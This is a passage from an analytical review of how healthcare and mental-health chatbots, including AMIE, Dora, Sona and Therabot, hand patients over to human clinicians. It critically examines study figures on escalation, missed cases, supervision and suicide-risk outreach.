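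Neuroscience News, which reprinted the University of Michigan's press release, reports that 82% of the AI-supported group completed all ten weeks, against 57% of those offered standard therapy. A recorded message is easier to fit into a week than a 45-minute call, so the two figures don't measure quite the same effort. The article also quotes Piette as saying that the same clinicians could treat twice as many patients. The hours would allow this, since a therapist with 30 hours a week for sessions can see 40 patients for 45 minutes each, or 80 if the average time halves. But she would then have to keep track of 80 people, any of whom may get worse. The trial shows that therapists spent less time per patient, but it doesn't show how they would cope with double the caseload. About 89% of the patients were men, the average age was 64, and recruitment and data collection ended in April 2020.

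*Guided internet-based treatment for anxiety and depression in Norwegian primary care* reports a trial of online therapy with some therapist support, apparently without AI. The treatment took less therapist time than usual care and had comparable outcomes on several measures, but the trial did not show that it was no worse on the main ones. A service that cuts human contact therefore has to measure patient outcomes as well as the hours it saves.

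Extra human coaching can be worth its added cost for people who are struggling. *An Adaptive Telephone Coaching Intervention* describes a randomised trial that offered phone coaching to people who were losing too little weight in an online programme. Brief coaching cost $65.62 per person, or $50.09 per additional kilogram lost, while extended coaching cost $167.69 per person, or $92.65 per additional kilogram. Both helped more people lose at least 5% of their weight, but after 12 months only the extended version had a significantly larger average weight loss than no coaching.

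### Time saved and time moved

A fall in one group's hours can hide a rise in another's. Here is an invented example for 100 patients:

| Staff | Minutes before | Minutes with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 1,000 | 400 |
| Nurses | 200 | 500 |
| Staff who audit transcripts | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,000 |

A report that counted only physicians' time would show a 60% saving, but total staff time falls by 17%. The change may still be worthwhile, since a nurse's hour costs less than a physician's and physicians may be scarcer. But if the clinic has no spare nurses, the 300 extra minutes of nursing work are added to a queue that may already be near its limit, and patients with alerts in that queue wait longer.

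Some services deliberately shift work from senior staff to less qualified staff or automated messages. *Automated Messaging Delivered Alongside Behavioral Treatment for Weight Loss* describes Project ReLearn, a US trial in which people in the AI group start with a month of weekly group sessions. For the next 11 months, they each get one of three contacts a week: a small group session by video, a 12-minute individual call or an automated message. A counsellor with a master's degree leads the groups, but a less qualified worker may make the individual calls. A fair cost comparison with standard treatment would have to count the hours of each kind of staff separately, along with the time senior staff spend supervising the others.

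Patients do some of the work too. Those in the pain trial answered an automated call every day for ten weeks. If each call took three minutes, which is only a guess, that comes to three and a half hours per patient, nearly half the phone time that the standard treatment would have taken.

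## Evidence from medical consultations and follow-up

Most of the workload figures so far come from formulas and simulations. Studies in working clinics show what happens with real patients, but in many of them a human decides when to step in, or every patient sees a clinician anyway. In the AMIE study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, every patient saw a clinician, and the protocol gave the power to interrupt a chat to the physicians watching, not to AMIE. The study's best-known result, that nobody had to stop any of the 100 completed chats, therefore reflects those physicians' decisions.

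### Who took part in the AMIE study

Brodeur and colleagues recruited adults from the practice, which has about 40,000 patients. Participants had booked a prompt appointment for a single new complaint and chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. The study excluded emergencies, as well as mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for them. It also excluded pregnant patients because the hospital's ethics board required it. Participants had to have English as their main language and use a computer instead of a phone. They were younger than the practice's usual urgent patients, more than half of whom were over 60.

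These restrictions were sensible for a first study, but they removed many of the people most likely to need a handoff. They also missed two patients who turned out during the chat to meet the exclusion criteria, one because of pregnancy and one because of mental health. In both cases, the reason for the visit on the patient's chart didn't match what the patient wanted to discuss. Of the 114 patients who started the study, 14 didn't complete it, including these two. Seven others had technical problems or departed from the protocol, and the system failed for the remaining five.

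Neither case counts as a safety stop, but an unsupervised service would have to notice such a change of subject and find someone suitable to take over. The two cases are almost 2% of the 114, even though staff had already screened the group for these problems.

### What the supervising physicians did

Seven internal medicine physicians shared the supervision, with one following each chat on a video call, out of the patient's sight. That physician could stop the chat on any of four preset grounds, such as potential clinical harm. After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment, read every transcript to check that the supervision was working, and left the protocol unchanged.

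The supervisor also spoke to the patient as soon as the chat ended, to answer questions and correct AMIE's mistakes, so supervisors had a reason not to interrupt. If AMIE had told the man with the new blood pressure dose that his tablets couldn't be making him dizzy, the supervisor could have let the chat finish and corrected this a few minutes later. Supervisors stopped no chats, which means they saw nothing too urgent to wait until the end. Someone using a chatbot alone at home has no supervisor to correct its mistakes afterwards.

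In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues report three occasions on which a supervisor made a remark to the patient about the case:

- One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient didn't have.
- One clarified when the patient should seek emergency care.
- One corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

The first two are the kind of moment at which an AI working alone ought to escalate, or at least ask another question.

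The published version gives a higher count. Schaekermann (2026), one of the study's senior authors, announced its publication on 8 October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that supervisors flagged one hallucination (a made-up statement) and gave clinical clarification in five cases. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future* describes the five as interactions in which supervisors added missing clinical information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at "as many as six".

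The one hallucination and five clarifications add up to six chats if no chat had both, which would explain the "as many as". The preprint's wrong operation date is probably the hallucination, and its other two remarks are probably among the five clarifications. That leaves three clarifications that the preprint didn't list, perhaps because the published version also counts smaller additions. The change from 100 chats to 98 doesn't explain the difference, since it leaves out two patients who never had their booked appointment.

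If the six were separate chats, a physician corrected or added something in about 6% of chats (95% interval roughly 2% to 13%). This figure is more useful than zero for anyone planning a service without live supervision, although it counts a wrong date the same as a question about a possible emergency. It also includes only what the supervisors noticed and chose to mention.

After the first 50 of the 100 chats, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash because the research servers had become slow. Brodeur and colleagues expected only a minimal loss of performance. But the study has about 50 chats with each model, and zero stops in 50 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

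Supervision also took physicians longer than the chat itself. Supervisors helped patients log in and share their screens, and older patients often needed long sessions because they typed slowly or had complicated histories. The five supervisors interviewed said they mostly observed during the chats. They had no complaints about AMIE's clinical reasoning overall but worried about how well it would triage urgent cases, which the study had largely excluded.

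A service can supervise less closely. Brodeur and colleagues mention Mo, a chatbot from Alan Health, for which a physician must rate each reply within 15 minutes. Nobody has to watch the conversation live, but if patients see the replies immediately, a mistake could go uncorrected for 15 minutes.

### Whether the doctors read what AMIE sent

Every patient already had an appointment, so the transfer to a clinician didn't depend on an alert. The doctors and nurse practitioners who were sent AMIE's transcripts and summaries returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. For 16 of those 60, they said they hadn't had a chance to read the material beforehand. That leaves only 44 visits, or 45% of all visits, for which there is confirmation that a clinician read it.

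This is a failure to receive the message, even though the clinic sometimes had days to deliver it. The system wasn't connected to the clinic's health records, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it. Brodeur and colleagues expect a connected system to do better, which seems likely. But a better connection wouldn't by itself fix another problem. Some clinicians complained that the material arrived outside the time they normally set aside for preparation, so they had to review the same patient more than once.

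When clinicians read the material, they found it helpful in 33 of the 44 cases and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 25. In interviews, they compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. According to TechTarget, one clinician reported that a patient seemed more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a type of blood cancer, as a possible diagnosis.

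AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Physicians who didn't know which plans came from AMIE found no significant difference in safety between its plans and the clinicians', but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The accuracy figures are less certain because about half of the final diagnoses relied on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test.

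The study had no comparison group. Live Well News reports that Google's parent company paid for it, and the trial registration, Beth Israel Lahey Health's *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting*, also lists industry funding. Báo Mới's *Thử nghiệm chatbot AI hỗ trợ bác sĩ*, a Vietnamese news report, says that Google will next run a trial across the United States comparing visits with and without the chatbot. That trial could show whether AMIE saves time or improves care, but it will show how well AMIE escalates only if AMIE has to decide which patients need a clinician.

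### Two Chinese studies in which every patient saw a specialist

The review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes a randomised trial of PreA, an intake chatbot that took histories and wrote referral reports at two centres in China. The trial analysed 2,069 patients. Physicians spent an average of 3.14 minutes with patients who had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes with those who hadn't used it. Patients who had used PreA also rated communication as easier.

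The saving of 1.27 minutes is large for such short visits and adds up to about 21 hours of specialists' time per 1,000 patients. Those patients spend about 58 hours chatting, at 3.5 minutes each, though they might have spent some of that time in a waiting room anyway.

PreA didn't have to pick out the difficult cases, because every patient saw a specialist. A clinic with enough specialists could do this instead of escalating selectively. This avoids missed escalations at intake, but the clinic still has to see every patient, so it would save far less time than a service whose AI could safely handle half of them alone.

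*Conversational Large Language Models for Vestibular Diagnosis in Outpatient Clinics* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that had to make its own diagnosis. Between March and May 2025, patients with dizziness or vertigo at five Chinese hospitals answered questions from DeepSeek-R1, a language model running on the hospitals' own servers. A nurse read the questions aloud and typed the answers. A specialist then examined each patient without seeing the agent's diagnosis.

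The agent agreed with the specialist in 140 of 176 cases, or 80%. Its prompt required it to end with a definite diagnosis instead of deferring. The prompt also flagged any conversation that passed 30 turns without a diagnosis, but a quick mistake wouldn't trigger that flag. The 36 disagreements couldn't affect anyone's care in this study. If the agent had worked without a specialist, those 36 people would have received a diagnosis that a specialist would reject, with no warning that it was doubtful.

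Lu and colleagues also excluded from the 176 another 14 patients whose specialist could reach only a probable diagnosis or none, because there was no firm answer to compare with. That is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but deferring would probably have been right for these patients. If all 14 counted as failures, agreement would fall from 80% to 74%.

Agreement was much better for some conditions than for others. The agent identified 43 of the 44 patients with benign paroxysmal positional vertigo, brief spells of spinning caused by loose crystals in the inner ear. It identified 19 of the 28 with persistent postural-perceptual dizziness, a long-lasting unsteadiness. A clinic might consider letting the agent handle positional vertigo on its own and escalate everything else.

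That would be a mistake, because these figures group patients by the specialist's diagnosis, which the agent doesn't know. The clinic needs to know how often the agent is right when it names positional vertigo. Suppose it had given that label to 15 of the 36 patients it got wrong. Then only 43 of the 58 patients with the label, or 74%, would have the condition. The dizzy man on the new blood pressure dose could be one of the other 15.

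The study also had a serious operational fault. In 11 of its 206 visits (about 5%, counting visits it later excluded), staff accidentally entered conversations from more than one patient into the same session. The chatbot in *SIM-UT* that confused a farmer with a new mother had a similar fault, but this one involved real patients.

### Follow-up calls that can escalate by themselves

Automated telephone follow-up is closer to the arrangement assumed in the argument for human backup, because the software talks to the patient alone and a clinician hears about the case only if the call leads to an escalation. In the Dutch study of cataract patients, the automated caller Dora flagged 51 of 87 people one week after surgery, and clinicians making their own calls found a concern in only one of them.

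Dora escalated 50 of 87 patients unnecessarily, and whether that is a burden depends on how the clinic followed up patients before. If staff used to phone all 87, they now have to follow up 51, so Dora has removed 41% of the calls. If staff previously waited for patients to report problems, Dora has created 50 extra reviews.

Dora's assessments also matched clinicians' much more often when the clinicians listened to recordings of its calls than when they phoned the patients themselves. Mishearing probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because clinicians listening to the recordings would have caught those errors. Patients may have described their symptoms differently in the two calls, or clinicians may have asked follow-up questions that showed a symptom to be harmless. If so, better questions would prevent more unnecessary escalations than better speech recognition would. Three of the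 four patients whose problems Dora missed at four weeks had no symptoms to report, so neither change would have helped them, and a clinician on the phone would probably have missed their problems too.

AI nurse calls can rely on fixed limits and danger signs, as the blood pressure service does. Brodeur and colleagues describe agents from the company Hippocratic AI that do only low-risk, non-diagnostic tasks and are also designed to hand off to nurses. Restricting the tasks reduces the harm a missed escalation can do, but a patient can still mention chest pain during a call about an appointment. To judge such a service, a clinic would need to know how many calls should have gone to a nurse but didn't, and it can't learn that from a count of successful transfers.

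### What Utah's pilot could measure

In Utah's prescription pilot, Doctronic's AI system renews medicines, a decision with direct consequences. The state's announcement described a plan but reported no results. The first stage is well suited to finding missed escalations because physicians check every renewal in advance, including those the AI would have approved by itself.

Suppose the AI escalates 20 of the first 250 patients' renewals and approves 230, and the physicians reject 4 of the 230. The state would then have a record of 4 missed escalations, all caught before the patient received the medicine. If the physicians also judged 15 of the 20 escalations necessary, the AI would have escalated 15 of the 19 renewals that needed it, a sensitivity of 79%. In the next stage, physicians check renewals only afterwards, so they can still find mistakes, but a patient may already have taken the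 medicine.

These figures would be only as reliable as the physicians' checks. A physician who sees only the prescription and the AI's summary may also miss the outdated treatments that worry the Utah Medical Licensing Board. The state could have a second physician examine a random sample of the patients without seeing the AI's decision. This would take more time but could find errors that both the AI and the first physician missed.

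### Why positive trials don't settle the question

In *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials of medical AI and classed 40 as positive. The 22 trials of conversational or adaptive systems showed the most consistent benefits, particularly in helping people manage chronic diseases, change their habits and keep to their treatment.

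This is good evidence that such systems can help, but a positive trial can provide little evidence about escalation, because the review judged each trial mainly by its primary outcome, such as blood sugar or symptoms. An app that lowers average blood sugar in 200 people could miss the two who needed urgent care, and the average would hardly change. Of the 54 trials, 12 compared the AI with no treatment or a waiting list, so they couldn't show whether it did better or worse than a nurse.

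Ceccarelli and colleagues also excluded systems that follow only fixed rules, because they didn't count these as AI. This was reasonable for their question, but it means the review would exclude a service that relied entirely on danger-sign rules, which trigger many of the escalations in live services.

### Which systems used the model's confidence

Among the systems with results from real patients, only Dora used a confidence score as one of its triggers for escalation, and that score measured whether the software had understood the patient's words.

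| System | What brings in a clinician | Role of measured confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE in Boston | The supervisor's judgement, plus an appointment for everyone | None during the chats |
| PreA | An appointment for everyone | None needed to reach a clinician |
| DeepSeek-R1 for dizziness | An appointment for everyone | None, as the agent had to conclude |
| Dora | Reported symptoms, or answers it couldn't capture | Understanding of the patient's words |
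| Blood pressure calls | Readings out of range or danger signs | None described |
| Doctronic in Utah | Physician checks, plus "uncertain" cases | Possible, but "uncertain" could also mean a fixed rule |

The AMIE study gives some indication of how a confidence trigger might have performed. During a conversation, AMIE keeps a working list of diagnoses with a probability for each. After the study, Brodeur and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract these probabilities at every turn and judge whether the diagnoses were right. AMIE's uncertainty fell by a similar amount during the conversation whether or not its final list was correct.

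This is a bad sign for a rule that escalates when AMIE's uncertainty remains high. AMIE's list missed the final diagnosis in 10 of the 98 cases. If a threshold flagged 30% of both the correct and the incorrect lists, it would escalate 3 of the 10 misses and about 26 of the 88 correct lists, which is no better than choosing 29 patients at random.

The real signal may be somewhat better than that, since similar falls in uncertainty could still end at different levels. There were also only ten misses, and a model from the same family as AMIE did the grading. A wrong list of diagnoses is an imperfect measure of the need for escalation, because a patient with a correctly identified heart problem may need a doctor much sooner than one whose harmless rash AMIE has misnamed.

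## Evidence from mental health support

In most of the medical studies, the patient was going to see a clinician whether or not the AI raised an alert. People who talk to a wellness app about their mood often have no appointment, so a professional may get involved only if there is an alert. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, followed such alerts in an app called Sona from the trigger to the phone call. They also counted how many of the flagged users a clinician reached, which few studies do.

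### From a questionnaire or a transcript to a phone call

Sona is a generative AI chatbot that people talk to by voice or text about their wellbeing. Two separate groups of US adults joined the study, the first in April 2026 and the second in July. Everyone began with the PHQ-9, a standard nine-item depression questionnaire. Its last item asks how often in the past two weeks the person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Any answer above 0 triggered an alert. The chatbot's language model didn't word or score the questions, so it had no part in the decision to escalate in phase 1.

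In Phase 2, the developers instructed Sona to ask a direct safety question when indirect warning signs, such as hopelessness and social withdrawal, appeared together. They also added a second trigger, a separate classifier running on Claude Opus 4.7 that read the whole transcript after each conversation ended. It raised an alert if it found evidence of suicidal thoughts, current or imminent self-harm, or imminent harm to others. It could use summaries of up to five earlier conversations as background, but these couldn't trigger an alert by themselves. The first trigger is a fixed rule and the second is a model's judgement that someone may be in danger, so neither is a confidence signal.

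When a user's questionnaire answer triggered an alert, a pop-up message gave the user the number of the 988 crisis line and said that someone from the team would be in touch. At the same time, a notification went to the clinical team's channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The first clinician to take the case posted an "eyes" emoji so that the others knew someone had it.

The clinician then phoned and went through the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), which cover recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. Anyone who answers yes to any of the first four questions is then asked a fifth, which is whether they are having thoughts of killing themselves right now. A yes to the fifth makes the result "acute positive". Positive results led to a longer assessment and, where needed, a written safety plan. If the person didn't pick up, the clinician emailed a list of services and called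 up to three more times over the next three days.

The system also kept prompting staff until they had documented every attempt and its outcome. All 365 alerts in the two phases ended with a complete record. But staff could complete the record without ever speaking to the user, so a closed alert means that staff followed the procedure but doesn't establish that the user is safe.

### Fast calls that most people didn't answer

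| | Phase 1 (April) | Phase 2 (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Questionnaire | Questionnaire or transcript |
| Clinical cover | Weekdays, 8:00 to 19:30 | Weekdays, 24 hours |
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| People who triggered an alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26.5%) |
| Alerts | 81 | 284 |
| Average response time | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| People reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |

The share of people with alerts doubled partly because phase 2 admitted only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, and partly because phase 2 counted alerts over 30 days instead of just at the first questionnaire. At the first questionnaire, 133 people in phase 2 (20.5%) gave an answer above 0. Another 39 triggered their first alert later in the month, so screening only at sign-up would have missed them.

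The first calls in phase 1 came quickly, half within 5.4 minutes and all within 54, but 56 of the 81 people never spoke to a clinician. Response time depends mostly on the staff, while reaching someone also depends on whether they hear the phone, trust an unknown number and want to talk. Calling after 5 minutes instead of 11 might reach a few more people who still have their phone in hand, but it wouldn't help with those who never answer unknown numbers.

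Sona's reach rate also looks low next to the one in *Suicide risk and REDCap*, which describes questionnaire alerts in FAAST, a clinical trial with no chatbot. Clinicians there made contact after 38 of 55 alerts (69%), with up to three attempts each. Sona's staff made contact after 98 of the 284 alerts in phase 2 (35%). The number of attempts doesn't explain the gap, since Sona's protocol allowed at least as many calls. Perhaps people in the FAAST trial were more used to hearing from its staff, whereas Sona's users had downloaded an app and were called by a stranger.

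Glasner and colleagues don't report how long it took to contact people after an alert. An average would be misleading because it would leave out anyone who was never reached. It would be more useful to report the share of all alerts, including unanswered ones, that led to contact within an hour, a day and a week.

The rise from 31% to 42% may be due to text messages, which the team added in phase 2 and which account for 28 of the 98 successful contacts. But phase 2 also counted email replies as successes. Phase 1 didn't, and counting the two people who acknowledged the email would have raised its rate to 33%. Many people in phase 2 also triggered more than one alert, which gave staff more chances to reach them.

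The average response time of 11.5 minutes covers only 91 of the 284 alerts, because Glasner and colleagues could not calculate a time for the other 193. They don't explain why, even though staff had documented every outreach attempt. If staff recorded times more reliably when they responded quickly, the true average is longer.

Weekends are a likely source of slow responses. Eleven alerts arrived when no clinical cover was scheduled, and eight came from conversations. The service could avoid giving people the questionnaire on a Saturday, but people could still talk to Sona. The longest recorded response time in phase 2 is 58 minutes, so either someone off duty answered these alerts quickly or their response times are among the missing ones.

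Most of the people the clinicians couldn't reach kept using the app. In phase 1, 48 of the 56 had at least one more conversation with Sona, for a total of 444 conversations. In phase 2, 55 of the 99 had at least one more. Glasner and colleagues rightly warn that this doesn't show that they were safe, but the service could still contact them through the app when they weren't answering the phone. Sona could have told them in the chat that a clinician had tried to call, and could have asked how they would prefer to talk. Glasner and colleagues suggest that future studies try prompts like these.

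### The person whom nobody reached for 30 days

One participant in phase 2 triggered an alert with the first questionnaire. The team tried several times to reach them by phone, email and text, and got no reply. Thirty days later, the follow-up questionnaire triggered another alert. The participant again didn't answer the phone but replied to text messages, reporting current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan.

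The participant declined the longer assessment and a safety plan, and the clinician couldn't reach the emergency contact. Judging that the danger might be imminent, the clinician asked the county's mental health crisis service for a welfare check, which the service arranged for local police to carry out. The participant told the police that they had no intention of suicide, received information about local services and did not go to hospital. The crisis service then followed up.

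Both times, the decision to escalate was right and staff followed the procedure. But the participant received only a list of services from the first handoff. Nobody spoke to the participant at the first alert, so it is unknown whether the danger was already acute.

This was the only acute result among the 75 people who completed the ASQ across both phases. Alerts had come from 253 people, so the risk level of the other 178 is unknown. If acute risk was as common among them as among the people assessed, two or three of them were also at acute risk. At the upper end of the 95% interval, 7.2%, the number would be about 13. The real number could be higher or lower, since people who avoid a call may differ from people who take it.

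### How many of the alerts were needed

The ASQ gives a rough estimate of the positive predictive value. In phase 1, 7 of the 22 people who completed it had a positive result (32%). In phase 2, 41 of 71 completed assessments were positive (58%), and some people completed more than one. These percentages cover only people who agreed to the questions and answered them. The ASQ is also a broad standard, because a suicide attempt years ago is enough for a positive result. Two of the seven people with positive results in phase 1 had no current suicidal thoughts.

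A negative result doesn't make the alert a mistake, but the threshold is low because the questionnaire item covers passive thoughts, such as feeling that one would be better off dead, as well as active thoughts of suicide. Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that this low threshold led to many calls, including many to people already in care. Of the people clinicians reached, 72% in phase 1 and 60% in phase 2 were already getting mental health support.

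For those people, the clinician qualified to respond may be their own therapist, who knows whether such thoughts are new. Glasner and colleagues suggest instead having the app give everyone the ASQ. A clinician would call at once after an acute result, while less urgent results would lead to safety planning materials and coordination with the person's existing provider. This would cut the number of calls considerably. But it would rely on people answering the most sensitive question honestly on a screen, and Glasner and colleagues say this would need testing first.

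### The classifier's near-perfect score

Glasner and colleagues also ran the transcript classifier, unchanged, on CRADLE-Dialogue, the benchmark of synthetic conversations that clinicians had labelled turn by turn. The classifier raised an alert for all 58 dialogues with ongoing active suicidal thoughts, a sensitivity of 100% (95% interval 93.8% to 100%). It wrongly flagged 2 of 309 clear negatives, a specificity of 99.4%.

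This is a strong result on an outside test, and the developers didn't tune the classifier on any of the dialogues. But the clear negatives contained neither a confirmed ongoing crisis nor any ambiguous sign of one. The analysis left out the unclear conversations, which are the ones most likely to cause unnecessary escalations in practice. The dialogues derive from an earlier benchmark by Byun and colleagues, which has 600 evaluation examples. If Glasner and colleagues used one dialogue per example, 233 dialogues, almost two in five, were in neither group. Some of those would be other emergencies, such as domestic violence, but many would be conversations in which a clinician would hesitate.

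The classifier also had an easier task than the models Byun and colleagues tested, which had to find the exact turn at which an alarm was due. It reads the transcript only after the conversation ends, by which time an ambiguous remark may have become explicit. But if someone mentions suicide five minutes into a 40-minute conversation, the alert goes out at least 35 minutes later, and the reported response time is counted only from then. Until the alert goes out, the person's safety depends on how Sona replies. Someone who leaves the app open without ending the conversation could wait longer, depending on how the software decides that a conversation has ended.

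The classifier's sensitivity on real conversations is unknown. Clinicians reviewed the available chats of people who had given a worrying questionnaire answer or triggered a conversational alert, and found no further case that needed an alert. They didn't review the chats of the other 478 participants, who had done neither, so they would have missed anyone who hid suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire but hinted at them in a chat the classifier didn't flag. Glasner and colleagues say they couldn't calculate the rate of missed disclosures from their data.

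### What the study can't settle

The authors evaluated a proprietary system, and their affiliations include a company, Digital Therapeutics. An independent team should therefore repeat the parts that depend on judgement, such as the search for missed cases. The affiliation is no reason to dismiss the counts, some of which are unflattering to the system.

The participants came from Prolific and CloudResearch, platforms where people take part in studies for pay, and they generally had a job or health insurance. Glasner and colleagues think the sample may understate how common suicidal thoughts are among people who turn to such apps. The reach rate among people who come to an app for help could also be higher or lower, because they may welcome a call about their feelings that a paid participant might ignore, or they may be avoiding contact with anyone.

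The study also had no comparison group. Every user who triggered a questionnaire alert got both the crisis line number and a call, so the study can't show whether the calls helped anyone more than the number alone would have. Glasner and colleagues argue that even incomplete contact may be a meaningful improvement on ordinary consumer chatbots, and cite a test of 29 chatbots in which none handled suicidal thoughts acceptably. This is a reasonable argument about process, but showing a benefit to users would require a trial comparing the full protocol with a cheaper one, such as the crisis number and a text message offering a call.

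### When a clinician reads the transcript first

*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the company Spring Health in which 125 US adults used a prototype chatbot for two weeks between September and November 2025. An automated classifier, set to be highly sensitive, monitored the conversations in real time for signs of harm to or by the user, including harm from someone else. A clinician read each flagged transcript within two hours and decided whether to call.

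Ten participants (8%) triggered one alert each, and none needed a call. Five of the alerts concerned possible self-harm, but those users had either mentioned death in another context, such as a panic attack or the loss of someone close, or described a risk factor such as feeling like a burden. Under Sona's protocol, a conversational alert led straight to an attempt at contact. In the pilot, clinicians read the transcript first, which took perhaps a few minutes per alert and spared ten people an unnecessary call.

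That doesn't make the pilot's arrangement safer. Its clinicians had up to two hours to respond, which would be a long time in an emergency, and the study was designed to avoid enrolling people likely to have one. It excluded people who had reported suicidal thoughts in the past two weeks, people with serious mental illness and people in psychotherapy. The first exclusion alone would have removed all 133 people who triggered an alert with Sona's first questionnaire in phase 2. With only ten alerts, the true share that needs a call could still be as high as 31%. The authors also work for the company developing the chatbot.

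The two designs could work together. A clinician could call at once when the user has been explicit, and read the transcript first when the alert comes from an ambiguous remark. A questionnaire answer gives the clinician much less to read, so a call may be the only way to find out what the user meant.

### Therabot and the staff behind it

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot relied on much closer supervision. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) studied 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Half got Therabot, which the Dartmouth team had built on two open models, Falcon-7B and LLaMA 2-70B, and trained on therapy dialogues written by experts. The rest went on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores on the 27-point PHQ-9 scale had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot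 and by 2.63 on the waiting list (Psychiatric News, *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, 2025).

During the trial, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as those giving medical advice. The 106 people with access to Therabot sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff intervened about once for every 1,000 messages, or about once for every four people.

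It is hard to tell how many of the 15 would have happened without constant supervision. According to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, Therabot had a crisis detection model that screened messages, and clinicians also supervised all of its replies. The published counts don't separate cases flagged by the software from those noticed by a person. The 13 corrections are more informative because they concern Therabot's own mistakes. Software may detect distress in what a user says, but a chatbot's bad medical advice won't trigger an escalation unless something else checks the reply.

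The trial therefore tested Therabot together with the people monitoring it. The fall in depression scores is good evidence for that combination, although a waiting list is a weak comparison. The result doesn't show that Therabot would be as safe or as effective alone. Safety concerns arose even though the trial had excluded people for suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis, so careful screening at the start evidently doesn't remove the need for someone to respond later.

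### Studies with nobody watching

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation* covers 21 studies from 11 countries, up to July 2025, and most reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot. Among the exceptions, clinicians in Britain's National Health Service supervised a chatbot called Limbic Care as part of group therapy. Human moderators of Clare and Emohaa reviewed flagged content, and trained counsellors watched VCounselor's replies live. Several studies had no detailed crisis procedure, and users were told to seek help elsewhere in an emergency.

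Missing monitoring also makes a chatbot's safety hard to judge. Only two of the 21 studies described a formal process for recording adverse events, and none defined what would count as one, so a study that reports no harm may have failed to detect it. The pilot of AI-supported group therapy in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* was better able to detect harm, because therapists could monitor the chatbot and the system could alert them. The system sent no alerts, so the handoff went untested, as it did in the AMIE chats, which nobody had to stop.

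One of the 21 systems did act on a confidence signal. TeaBot, which helps people question distorted thoughts, could decline to classify a thought when its confidence was too low. But abstaining is only part of escalation, because it doesn't connect the user to a person.

The review questions whether reading every message, as the Therabot team did, could work on a large scale. It suggests that classifiers pick out conversations for human review instead. Sona's phase 2 is close to that design, and its results suggest that getting the classifier right may be easier than getting the user to respond.

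### Being called, and what people may stop saying

Glasner and colleagues interviewed seven participants from phase 2 who had triggered an alert. They generally liked hearing from a human, even when they felt they hadn't needed it. One said the call showed that "people were concerned about me, and that made me feel good". Another, who had only been talking about the past and was not in crisis, found the call "a little heartwarming", although it was unnecessary by a strict standard.

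They were also surprised that a clinician called. Several had expected an automated message or a hotline number, and some remembered reading that a clinician might call but hadn't believed it. One was uneasy about giving an emergency contact's number to a stranger who called unexpectedly. They suggested explaining the calls on a separate page at sign-up, instead of in a line in the terms of service, and giving an estimate of when the call would come.

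The interviews covered only seven people, all of whom had been in touch with a clinician. They included none of the 99 people the team never reached in phase 2, who are the most likely to have disliked the calls.

Clinicians seem to want this kind of link too. Hipgrave, Goldie and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing risks and benefits*, interviewed 23 mental health professionals, most of them Australian. Several thought that a chatbot could benefit suicidal clients only if it was connected to human services. Participants also watched a demonstration in which a chatbot only told a suicidal user to contact a crisis line, which reinforced some participants' doubts. One asked, "who gets flagged to follow up on that?" Many participants knew the interviewers, who had made the demonstration, but this would more likely have softened their criticism.

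The main argument against human outreach is that it may make people say less. Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that he thought people felt comfortable with a bot because nobody was judging them. A user who knows that an honest answer will bring a phone call, and possibly a visit from the police, may choose 0 on the questionnaire. Glasner and colleagues raise this concern themselves. They add that some of the people who never answered may have been avoiding the call, so the same fear could lower both the number of alerts and the reach rate.

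However, 133 people in phase 2 reported such thoughts after the app had told them that someone might call. The interviews suggest that some users didn't take the notice seriously, which makes this finding less reassuring. People who have already had a call know that they could really get another. At the 30-day follow-up, 83 people who had first answered above 0 filled in the questionnaire again, and 45 of them answered 0. They may have felt better, or they may not have wanted another call. Comparing those who had spoken to a clinician with those who hadn't would give a first indication of which it was.

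Hiding the possibility of a call would be dishonest, and the users who were surprised asked for more warning. A service could instead reword the warning to explain that most answers lead to an offer of a call, which the user can decline, and that staff will contact someone else only if they believe a life is in danger. Glasner and colleagues similarly suggest keeping direct contact for the more serious disclosures. Randomly assigning new users to different wordings would show whether a gentler one leads to more honest answers, and whether more people then answer the phone.

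## Evidence from health coaching

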